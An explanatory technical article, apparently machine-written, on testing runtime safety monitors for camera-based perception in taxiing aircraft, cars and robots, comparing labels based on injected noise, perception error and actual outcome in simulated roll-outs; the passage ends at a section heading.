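# Testing perception safety monitors with noise injected into simulated roll-outs, and where synthetic labels mislead

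## Safety monitors, roll-outs and the shortage of failure labels

A safety monitor is a classifier that runs alongside the perception system of a robot or vehicle and raises an alarm when that system's output is unsafe to use. Researchers also call it a safety classifier, a failure detector or a runtime monitor. Monitors are needed because these machines now steer using estimates of their position and surroundings that neural networks produce from camera images. Such networks can be confidently wrong, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Because the networks learn from examples, their developers also have no full specification against which to prove them correct.

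Testing a safety monitor requires cases where the right answer is known, including failures, but real failures are rare. Developers therefore often produce them in simulation. They degrade the system's input by a known amount, using pixel noise, blur or fog, and score the monitor against a record of either the degradation or what happened next. This method is repeatable and needs no accidents, but it can mislead. A label that records added noise doesn't establish whether the system was in danger, and noise doesn't imitate every cause of failure. For example, a change of heading alters what is in the camera's view, whereas noise alters only the picture quality.

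### What a monitor observes and what an alarm sets off

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which keep a system safe after another part of it has gone wrong. Such a mechanism needs a detector and a response. In *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the detector computes a risk score s(t) at each time step t from everything observed so far. The developer fixes a threshold δ, and the alarm goes off at the first step where s(t) exceeds δ. If the score never exceeds δ, the detection time counts as infinite.

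Detectors differ in what they take as input. Some examine the raw image, which works well for sensor defects and changes in light or weather but less well for subtle changes in content. Others use the network's internal activations, which carry more information about how the network has processed the image, but Ferreira and colleagues find no agreement on which layer to use. A third group uses only the output, such as the network's stated confidence or the fact that an object flickers in and out of successive video frames. A detector can also compare the output with data from another sensor, such as a laser scanner or a second camera. Detectors also differ in what they are meant to detect. Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs and monitors that look for the model's own errors, so testers must define "unsafe" before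 they start.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes monitors that the avionics company Collins Aerospace designed for an aircraft that taxis by camera. One estimates the aircraft's sideways position by integrating GPS velocity. Another finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection, and an inertial monitor takes over when neither is available. A further monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway.

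The right response depends on the machine. For robot arms, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) mentions stopping, replanning, using a fallback strategy and calling for human help. For cars, Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. For the taxiing aircraft, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tried two gentler responses. The first replaces the camera estimate with a noisy position of the kind GPS might supply. The second lowers the speed by 0.01 m/s for every image the monitor flags, until a safe image arrives or the aircraft stops. With the second response, the aircraft left the runway from 14.83% of starting conditions, down from 25.75%.

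### TaxiNet, an aircraft that steers by camera

The taxiing aircraft is a standard test case called TaxiNet. Boeing developed the original as an experimental system for a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead, and a neural network estimates cross-track error and heading error from each image. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines cross-track error as the horizontal distance between the runway centreline and the aircraft's long axis, and heading error as the angle between their directions. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The failure to avoid is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft goes off the side of the runway.

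The name covers networks of very different sizes, so a failure rate measured on one version is little guide to the failure rate of another. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial taxiing network that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels and has around 100 layers and more than two million parameters. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) shrank the image to 8 × 16 grey pixels and used a network with 32 hidden activation units.

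Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the equations for the small version. The state consists of the cross-track position p, in metres, and the heading error θ. In each time step Δt they change as follows:

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v / L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed of 5 m/s, L is the distance of 5 m between front and back wheels, and φ is the steering angle. The controller sets that angle from the network's estimates, written with a hat:

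φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

Angles in this rule are in degrees, so the change of heading in the second equation, which is in radians, must be converted. The simulations use a runway at Grant County International Airport whose edges lie 10 m either side of the centreline, so failure means |p| ≥ 10.

For example, an aircraft might start 5 m to one side of the line, pointing 10° further away from it, with the simulator rendering one image per second. If the network estimates its position and heading correctly from the first image, the controller computes φ = −0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10 = −8.1°. During the next second the aircraft still drifts outwards, to 5 + 5 sin 10° ≈ 5.87 m, while its heading error falls from 10° to about 1.8°. The simulator then renders an image from the new state, and the loop repeats. A second later the aircraft is 6.03 m out and has begun to point back towards the line.

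Now suppose the first estimate is wrong, and the network reports 2 m and 0°. The steering angle is then only −1.5°. After one second the position is the same as before, 5.87 m, because it depends on the old heading. But the heading error is still 8.5°, so the first perception error has changed the view of the runway in the next image. Even a perfect second estimate comes too late to stop the aircraft from reaching 6.61 m.

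### Single images and whole runs

Engineers test with roll-outs to include that feedback. A roll-out is one simulated run of the whole system from a starting state, in which each action affects what the camera records next. This is called closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, the network receives a fixed set of images, and its output doesn't control the system.

Julian and colleagues show that a system can perform well under ordinary conditions and still be unsafe. They ran 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud, starting the aircraft up to 5 m from the centreline. After 20 seconds it was on average 0.29 m from the centreline and never more than about 1 m. They then searched for sequences of small image disturbances, each computed to push the steering as far as possible one way or the other. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.028 per pixel took the aircraft off the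 taxiway in 26 steps, and changes of at most 0.04 did so in 11. At 0.027 the search found no failure. Each disturbance has little effect alone, and a test on separate images doesn't measure their combined effect.

A search of this kind finds what an unlucky or hostile sequence could do, not what is likely to happen. Katz and colleagues also object that the search covers only noise and leaves out changes in the scene, such as lighting and skid marks.

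### Why failure labels are scarce

A ground-truth label is the answer a tester uses to score the monitor, taken from information that the monitor does not have. Such labels are hard to obtain in operation, partly because failures are rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the main safety problem of self-driving cars to the rarity of dangerous events, even over millions of test miles on public roads, combined with the enormous variety of situations that might produce one. The paper finds the same problem in aerospace and medical diagnosis. If one image in 100,000 came shortly before a failure, a test set with 100 such images would require ten million images.

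The true state is usually missing as well. Each stored image comes with the network's estimate of the aircraft's position, but that estimate is what needs checking. Another sensor can help, but it has its own errors. In Cofer's design, the position derived from GPS velocity has to be reset periodically using the computer-vision estimate. Interventions remove more labels, because the record doesn't show whether an aircraft that stopped early would have left the runway.

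Even when a failure is on record, someone has to decide when it began. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who monitor robot arms that stack blocks and pour coffee beans, did this by hand. They collected 600 simulated roll-outs and 120 on a real robot, half of them failures in each case. In every failed run they marked the time step at which the failure occurred, and all later steps counted as failed. They had to label 360 runs for a dozen tasks, and every new task or robot requires more labelling. Using a simulator did not remove the need for hand labelling, since 300 of the 360 runs were simulated. Some onsets must also be hard to place, because in the pouring task the failure may occupy only a small part of the image.

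Liu and colleagues avoid the marking by using only the outcome of the whole run. They label every step of a successful run 0. In a failed run of T steps, numbered from 0, step t gets the label t/(T − 1), which rises evenly from 0 to 1. This assumes that danger grows at a steady rate. But an aircraft that starts 9 m from the centreline and points at the grass is in danger from the first image, which this scheme would label 0.

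### What a simulator supplies

A simulator stores the true state, so its images can be labelled exactly without a human annotator. Katz and colleagues produced 10,000 labelled images this way by drawing random combinations of cross-track position and heading error and rendering the runway from each. A roll-out also provides the outcome, because the software can check at every step whether the aircraft is still on the runway.

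Simulation also lets researchers repeat a failed run with one component replaced, which they could not do on a real runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran Boeing's version of the system more than 4,000 times for 30 seconds each in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of the runs. Only 55.2% met the stated requirement, which was to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. The researchers then repeated the failed cases using the true cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, which showed that the failures came from perception and not from the steering controller.

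They could also remove a single feature of the scene. The system performed erratically on clear afternoons, and the team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator and changed nothing else, the erratic behaviour disappeared. A simulator can add a disturbance just as easily. In the taxiing test of *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, the aircraft starts from the state in the worked example, 5 m and 10°, with random Gaussian noise on every pixel. After 100 m of taxiing, it could no longer be relied on to be within 1 m of the centreline with the required likelihood of 90%.

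Producing simulated labels takes computing time. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that a million roll-outs of TaxiNet, at six seconds each, would take about 70 days, with about 40% of that time spent rendering images. They calculated the unsafe starting states by another method in about 15 hours. Simulated labels are also exact only for the simulated world, whose images and motions may differ from the real ones.

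### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

With labels in hand, scoring starts from four counts. The figures below are invented, for a monitor tested on 1,000 images.

| | Unsafe images | Safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 45 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that it does not flag, 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 90% of these images but miss every unsafe case.

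Recall alone is no better, since a monitor that always raises the alarm has a recall of 100%. Chakraborty and colleagues' detector showed a milder version of this problem on one test runway in clear evening weather, where it caught 99.4% of the unsafe images but had an accuracy of only 84.8%. Since it missed so few unsafe images, nearly all its errors must have been safe images that it flagged as unsafe.

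All these figures change when the developer moves the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two unsafe images score 0.9 and 0.6, and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The unsafe image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

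The result still depends on whether each case is a whole run or a single time step. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored their monitor both ways on the same 600 simulated roll-outs. The AUROC was 0.909 when each run had one label and the highest score in the run served as the monitor's verdict. It was 0.788 when each time step had its own label, assigned using the hand-marked onsets.

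## Deciding what the label says

A label for a simulated image can record that the tester degraded the image, that the network's estimate was wrong by more than a tolerance, or that the aircraft later left the runway. These often occur together, because heavy degradation tends to cause errors and errors tend to cause accidents. But one occurs without the others often enough that a monitor can score perfectly against one label and poorly against another.

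### Injection, error and outcome

Let p and θ be the true cross-track position and heading error, with a hat for the network's estimates, as before. Let c be the severity of the degradation that the tester adds to an image, with c = 0 for a clean one. Each label for time step t is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not:

- Injection label: c(t) > 0
- Error label: |p̂(t) − p(t)| > ε_p or |θ̂(t) − θ(t)| > ε_θ
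- Outcome label: |p(τ)| ≥ 10 m at some time τ between t and t + T

The tester chooses the tolerances ε_p and ε_θ and the horizon T, which is how far ahead to look for a failure. A whole run can also have one label of each kind, which is 1 if that label's condition holds at any step.

The tester can assign the injection label from the test settings alone. To compute the error label, the tester needs the true state, which a simulator stores, but can work on one image at a time. The outcome label requires a roll-out or a calculation that replaces one. It also depends on the whole system, so a new steering rule or a different speed can change it even if the image and the network's estimate stay the same.

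The word "fault" can confuse these distinctions. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) uses it for both physical malfunctions, such as a damaged sensor, and algorithm errors. By the definitions above, simulated sensor damage is an injected degradation, and it leads to a perception fault only if the resulting estimate is outside the tolerance.

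An invented set of 1,000 roll-outs shows how much the choice of label matters. The tester adds noise to half of them.

| | Leaves the runway | Stays on the runway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Clean | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Suppose a monitor raises the alarm in every noisy run and in no clean one. Scored against the injection label, it has a recall of 100% and no false alarms. When the outcome label is used instead, it flags 100 of the 125 failures, a recall of 80%, and 400 of the 875 safe runs, a false-alarm rate of 46%. The 25 failures it misses all happen in clean runs.

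The 80% recall depends on the tester's decision to make half the runs noisy. If one run in 100 were noisy and the failure rates stayed at 20% with noise and 5% without, the same monitor would catch about 4% of the failures.

Suppose a second monitor responds to the aircraft's position near the edge and not to noise. It flags 80 of the noisy failures, 20 of the clean failures, 20 safe noisy runs and 24 safe clean runs. Its recall against the outcome label is also 80%, but its false-alarm rate is only 5%. Its recall against the injection label is 20%, so a tester who relied on that label would reject the better monitor.

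### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Much research on monitors has used something close to the injection label. Studies of out-of-distribution detection test whether a monitor can separate images that resemble the training data from images that do not, and researchers often make the unfamiliar images by perturbing ordinary ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should instead be tested on whether it rejects the network's errors.

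They define the two tasks as follows. Let f(x) be the network's answer for input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect error monitor raises the alarm exactly when x lies outside D_f, whereas a perfect detector of unusual inputs raises it exactly when x lies outside D_ID, the set of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Because D_ID does not depend on f, two networks with the same training data would get the same alarms from this detector, even if they made errors on different images. For a network that estimates a position, f(x) = Ω(x) has to mean that the estimate is correct to within a tolerance, and this criterion gives the error label.

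A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, in which case an alarm would reject a good answer. It may also err on a familiar image, which even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would accept.

The boundary of D_ID is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened an image classifier's test photographs, its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Any cutoff for "unusual" brightness would be arbitrary. A tester who sets the injection label to 1 for any severity above zero is also choosing an arbitrary cutoff, and a strict one.

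To measure the consequences, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by telling it which inputs were unusual. They tested it in 54 scenarios, using 27 test sets with each of two networks. When the unusual images showed classes that the network had never learned, the detector's median recall for the network's errors was below 93%, because the network also made errors on ordinary images, which the detector did not flag. Recall was lower for perturbed images, and many of the alarms on those images rejected correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were scored on detecting network errors or unusual inputs. One called Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual inputs.

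Dario and colleagues report a more recent case from aviation, in which a network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their monitor for unusual inputs checks each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the range in the training data. On 2,212 unmodified test images, the network erred on 20.2%. The monitor correctly rejected 4.1% of all images and wrongly rejected 15.0%. Its recall was therefore 20% and its false-alarm rate 19%, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

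The same monitor flagged 99.8% of the images with the mildest level of Gaussian noise. It caught every error the network made, on 31.9% of the images, but it also rejected another 67.9% on which the network was right. Its perfect recall therefore shows that it detects noise, but gives almost no evidence about whether it can detect errors.

By contrast, a medium level of frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%. The monitor still flagged only 19% of the images, the same share as without any blur, so it missed most of the errors.

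Dario and colleagues defend the high rejection rate by arguing that such corruptions are rare in practice. This is reasonable for a monitor meant to check operating conditions, and the injection label suits that purpose, since an operator may well want to stop whenever the camera is noisy. The label becomes misleading when a developer presents the result as evidence that the monitor catches errors.

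Many monitors use the internal features or the confidence of a classifier trained on ordinary data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither shows whether an input comes from a new distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a monitor based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. So a monitor of this type can fail even when it is scored only on separating injected inputs from ordinary ones.

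### Large errors that do no harm, and small ones that do

The error label is closer to what matters, but it ignores where an error happens. For example, two aircraft could follow the TaxiNet equations, with one image per second and every estimate correct after the first.

Aircraft A is on the centreline and points straight along it, but the network estimates an offset of 4 m and a heading error of 5°. The controller steers by −0.74 × 4 − 0.44 × 5 = −5.2°. The aircraft strays at most 0.83 m from the line and then returns.

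Aircraft B is 9.2 m from the centreline and points 8° outwards. The network estimates 7.2 m and 3°, so the position error is half of A's and the heading error is the same. The controller steers by −6.6° instead of the −10.3° it would have used with the true state. Two seconds after the start, the aircraft is 10.01 m from the centreline and has left the runway. With a correct first estimate, it would have gone no further than 9.90 m.

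With tolerances of 3 m and 6°, the error label marks A as unsafe and B as safe. No other tolerances would correct this, because any strict enough to mark B as unsafe would also mark A as unsafe.

For cars, too, the effect of a perception failure depends on the circumstances. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares how the same probability of perception failure, such as one in 1,000, affects safety in different driving situations. At high speed, failures reduce safety more on the open road than at an intersection, while at low speed the reverse is true.

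Perception-error labels and collision labels can also disagree because of timing. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s. Each of these runs contained a serious perception error, but only 27.3% ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 s late on average. The perception-error label at the moment of impact could therefore be 0.

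The same experiments show that a tester must also define failure carefully. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the gap to another vehicle fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception. If the outcome label records only collisions, those near misses count as safe. A tester can include them by defining failure as a gap below some minimum distance.

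*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a compromise for recorded data, where no roll-out is possible. It rates each error by the effort the car would then need to avoid a collision. This separates serious errors from trivial ones without a complete control system. The rating is still an estimate, because a recording cannot show whether the car would have corrected its course in time.

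### Computing which states lead off the runway

Chakraborty and colleagues give single images an outcome label. They call an image unsafe if the aircraft, starting from the state in which the camera records it, would leave the runway under the camera-based controller. To find all such states they compute a backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the system reaches a failure within a time T. The calculation has five steps:

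1. Measure the margin of safety in each state. For this runway the margin can be l(x) = 10 − |p|, the distance in metres to the edge. It is zero or negative once the aircraft has left the runway.
2. Find out what the controller does in each state. The simulator renders an image for a large sample of states, the network processes it, and the researchers record the steering command. They can then predict the aircraft's motion from its state without rendering any more images.
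3. Define V(x, t) as the smallest margin at any time from t to T, if the aircraft is in state x at time t.
4. Calculate V backwards from the end. At time T nothing more can happen, so V(x, T) = l(x). One time step earlier, V(x, t) = min{l(x), V(x′, t + Δt)}, where x′ is the state that follows x.
5. Collect the states for which V(x, 0) ≤ 0. They form the tube. Images from states inside it get the label 1, and all others get 0.

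The aircraft in the earlier worked example, which started at 5 m and 10°, had margins of 5, 4.13 and 3.97 m before it turned back. Working backwards gives a V of 3.97 at each of these states, so the starting state is outside the tube. An aircraft at 9 m pointing 15° outwards will be at 10.29 m a second later. Its V is at most −0.29, so it is inside the tube.

In continuous time, step 4 becomes a differential equation:

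min{∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V} = 0

f gives the aircraft's motion, and π is the camera-based controller's command. The equation requires V to stay constant along the aircraft's path, except where the current margin is the smallest.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, solved the equation on a grid of about a million points, with 101 values for each of three variables (cross-track position, distance along the runway and heading). They computed 12 tubes for different runways, times of day and cloud conditions, and drew 20,000 random states for each. This gave them 240,000 labelled images without hand-labelling.

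A grid grows quickly with each added variable, so in the later work Chakraborty and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V for any state, time of day and cloud condition. The whole computation took 15 hours. Training the network took two of those, and rendering images and running TaxiNet on them took most of the rest. They put the grid method at about 19 hours for the same task.

Running a million roll-outs instead, which they estimated would take 70 days, is slow because every step of every run needs a new image. The tube needs one image per sampled state and reuses the result for all paths through that state. But the comparison assumes the tester wants to cover the whole state space. A test set may need only 10,000 roll-outs, which would take about 17 hours at six seconds each.

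The tube is also an approximation, so labels near its boundary can be wrong, and it helps to check some of them with roll-outs. The method assumes that the state and the conditions fully determine the steering command. If the tester adds fresh random noise to each image, the same state can lead to different commands and different outcomes. The label then has to be a probability, which the tester can estimate by repeating the roll-out with different noise.

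Chakraborty and colleagues checked the error label against the tube by marking every state in which TaxiNet's prediction error exceeded 0.45. They found two kinds of disagreement. From one marked state, the aircraft stayed on the runway, probably because the controller could absorb the error. The aircraft ended up off the runway from another state where the error was below the threshold. The mismatch remained at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6. Gupta and colleagues had found the same two kinds of counterexample.

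Both teams also tried a label that doesn't require knowing the true state. They trained five versions of TaxiNet and marked a state as a failure if the versions disagreed too much. All five agreed on a wrong answer in some unsafe states and disagreed in some harmless states near the middle.

One failure found using the tube shows that image quality may have little to do with safety. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway on a clear morning because the network mistook a well-lit side marking for the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same state. A monitor that treated the darker image as degraded would have raised the alarm in the safe run instead of the unsafe one. From another state, however, the aircraft failed at night because the network could not make out the centreline.

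### Re-running a failure with the true state

An outcome label records that a run failed, but not why. Fremont's team traced failures to perception by repeating the runs with the true state in place of the network's estimates. Each repeat must use the same starting state, conditions and random numbers as the original run.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied it to a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 test scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect observation, but it collided or left its lane in 45 with the real perception module. Only perception differed between the two sets of runs, so it accounts for all 45 failures.

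These results could also mislead anyone who tests a monitor on them. Five of the six weather conditions were combinations of fog and rain that the researchers had deliberately made extreme. All 45 runs in those conditions were unsafe, and all nine runs under a clear sky were safe. The injection label and the outcome label therefore agree in every scenario, and a monitor that only recognised bad weather would score perfectly against either.

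The agreement disappears when the system changes. Miao and colleagues added a module that estimates which true states could lie behind an observation and steers as if the riskiest one were real. The module made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. The weather had not changed, so the bad-weather monitor would still flag all 45. It would catch the 12 remaining failures but also flag 33 of the 42 scenarios that were now safe, a false-alarm rate of 79%. The controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 remaining failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another.

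If a run fails even with the true state, perception is not the only problem. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an aircraft starting too close to the edge left the runway in all the conditions they examined, because it could not turn in time. Such runs belong among the unsafe ones if an alarm could still lead to a useful response, such as braking, but are better left out if the purpose is to test how well the monitor recognises bad perception.

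The method shows that the failure depended on the estimates but doesn't identify which ones. Supplying the true state for only a few seconds at a time can narrow this down. The method also doesn't show that the injected noise caused the failure, since the network might have erred on the clean images too. Checking this requires repeating the run without the noise. In the invented set of 1,000 roll-outs, 5% of clean runs fail, so about 25 of the 100 noisy failures would probably have happened without the noise, assuming that noise never prevents a failure.

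The tester also needs a similar re-run when the monitor's alarm triggers a response. If the aircraft brakes and stays on the runway, the alarm looks false. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that preventing a failure does not by itself make the preceding alarm false. The tester should therefore take the outcome label from a run in which the monitor cannot affect the controls.

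### How early the unsafe label should begin

A failed run contains many images from before the failure, and the tester must decide which of them count as unsafe. In a simulation without randomness, every state of a failed run leads to the failure, including the first, so the outcome alone can't separate safe images from unsafe ones. The horizon T therefore sets how long before the failure the unsafe label begins. Gupta and colleagues used 8 seconds and Chakraborty and colleagues later used 10, which would label two more seconds of images unsafe in the same run off the runway.

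Stocco, Weiss and colleagues gave an early answer to this question in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which presents SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars. SelfOracle uses a neural network trained to reproduce camera images from normal driving, and it raises the alarm when the reproduction is poor. They defined a failure as a collision or a departure from the road. They did not use steering-angle errors, because the best angle is generally unknown and depends on things like the car's speed.

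They divided the images before and after each failure into periods. For a failure at frame 1,000, the scheme is as follows:

| Frames | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 919 | Normal, in windows of 30 frames |
| 920–949 | Anomalous, so the monitor should raise the alarm |
| 950–999 | Reaction period, without a label |
| 1,000 | Failure |
| 1,001–1,060 | Ignored while the car recovers |

The simulator produced 10 to 12 frames per second, so the anomalous window began about seven or eight seconds before the failure and ended more than four seconds before it. A first alarm at frame 960 would count as a miss because it would leave too little time to respond. The 60 frames after the failure were left out so that images of a car that had just crashed did not count as normal driving.

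The length of the reaction period should depend on the response the alarm triggers. If the taxiing aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image, as in the response described earlier, it needs 500 flagged images to stop from 5 m/s. That takes 20 seconds at the 25 images per second that Chakraborty and colleagues' system can process. A label that begins 10 seconds before the failure is therefore too late for a complete stop, although slowing down may be enough for the controller to recover.

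Starting the label too late also penalises monitors that predict failures well. Liu and colleagues combine a detector, which recognises a failure once it is visible, with a predictor that also uses the robot's next actions. In one run, a robot arm tilted a mug while putting it down. The predictor raised the alarm first, and the detector followed as the failure became easier to see. If the unsafe label began only when the tilt was obvious, the predictor's early alarm would count as a false alarm.

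But a label that begins too early marks images that contain no sign of danger. If noise starts three seconds before an aircraft leaves the runway and the label starts ten seconds before, seven seconds of clean images may count as unsafe although nothing has yet gone wrong. A monitor can then improve its score only by raising the alarm on ordinary images. The tester can avoid this by recording when the noise began and checking whether the run was already heading for failure by then.

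Many of a monitor's alarms in injected conditions may also not precede a failure. Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations, most with darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew and faded in a 60-second cycle. They set its alarm threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate in normal driving. The version with the highest recall flagged 405 of 526 anomalous windows (77%). It also raised 1,027 false alarms in the runs with injected conditions, so only 28% of its alarms there came before a failure.

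Stocco and colleagues then lengthened the reaction period, expecting prediction to become much harder. Performance fell only slightly, even six seconds before the failure. They warn that the injected conditions may partly explain this, since they intensified gradually and were present long before the car crashed. The monitor may have been responding to the weather, even though the label recorded crashes.

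## Injecting degradations and recording the labels

A tester who wants labelled roll-outs with known degradations has six things to settle:

1. Where the degradation enters the system: the scene, the lens and sensor, the finished image or the output of perception.
2. What type it is and how severe it can be.
3. When it starts and how long it lasts.
4. Which random seeds to use, so that anyone can repeat the run exactly.
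5. How to run a clean twin, which is the same roll-out without the degradation.
6. What to log at each time step, including the settings of the degradation and the true state.

With a complete log, the tester can compute the injection, error and outcome labels from the same runs, without having to choose one type in advance.

### Where the degradation enters

A change to the scene passes through the whole simulated camera, so fog on an airfield fades distant markings more than near ones. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of this kind for aircraft that use cameras to find their position during landing. It varies the light, the weather, the runway's appearance and objects such as birds that hide part of the runway. The flight path, camera and runway geometry stay the same, so any difference between two image sequences comes from visibility, not the aircraft's motion.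 But the simulator sets the path in advance, so the test is open-loop. The sequences can supply injection and error labels but not outcome labels, and they leave out the changes of view that bad steering would cause.

Zhu and colleagues also distinguish a changed scene from a fault. Widening the runway in both the rendered scene and the stored map creates a new airport, which a sound system should handle. If the tester changes only the map, the system has wrong information about the runway, and an alarm is justified. The images alone may not show which change the tester made, so the log must include it.

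Dirt, poor focus, glare and electronic noise arise in the lens or sensor, so simulating them there keeps the physics right. Part of a sensor's noise comes from the random arrival of photons, so its strength depends on brightness, and the camera's compression then alters it. Adding noise of the same strength to every pixel of the finished image reproduces neither effect. However, a sensor model doesn't change the simulated scene, so adding water to the lens doesn't make the runway wet.

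Degradations are easiest to inject into the finished image, because the tester needs no access to the renderer. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from the literature and built a library that applies them while a driving simulation is running. The faster of their two simulators produced an image every 33.3 ms, so they left out zoom blur, which took 95.6 ms to compute. Steering commands would have arrived late, and the car might have crashed because of the delay rather than the blur.

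A simple edit also treats near and distant objects alike. A uniform grey overlay, for instance, hides a marking 5 m away as much as one 500 m away. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, corrects this for fog by estimating the depth of each pixel. The new brightness of pixel x is

I′(x) = I(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β D(x))

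I is the original brightness, A is the brightness of the fog, and D is the relative depth, from 0 to 1. β increases with severity. With β = 2, an object at depth 0.1 contributes 82% of its original brightness and one at depth 1 contributes 14%.

A change of heading brings new scenery into view, and editing an image cannot add scenery from outside its frame. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded rotation and shear because these can distort an image so much that even a human could not choose a valid steering command.

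The remaining option is to leave the image alone and change the network's output, for instance by adding 2 m to TaxiNet's estimate of cross-track position. The tester can then set the perception error exactly, without a realistic camera model. But a monitor that examines the image will not detect anything, because the image is clean. This method suits monitors that compare the estimate with another sensor or with earlier estimates, and tests of how much error the controller can tolerate.

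*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations in which a self-driving car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five vehicles that had right of way. The module that injected hallucinations, the paper's term for false perceptions that reach the controller, was on in 9,661 runs and off in 8,695. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the runs with the module off. The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without.

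| Injected error | What reaches the controller | Relative odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All vehicles within an angle of 40° to 60° are missing | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | All positions are off by an angle of 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Phantom | There is an extra vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | The data are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
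| Linear drift | All distances are wrong by the same random factor, between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The size of an injected error was a poor guide to its effect. An angular drift of 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while 25° to the left made no significant difference. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to features of the scenario, such as traffic coming from the left. Labelling drifts only by the size of the angle would therefore give both the same danger rating. When the missing or phantom vehicle was the third in line, the odds of a collision fell to 0.24 times the baseline.

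### Choosing the type and the range of severity

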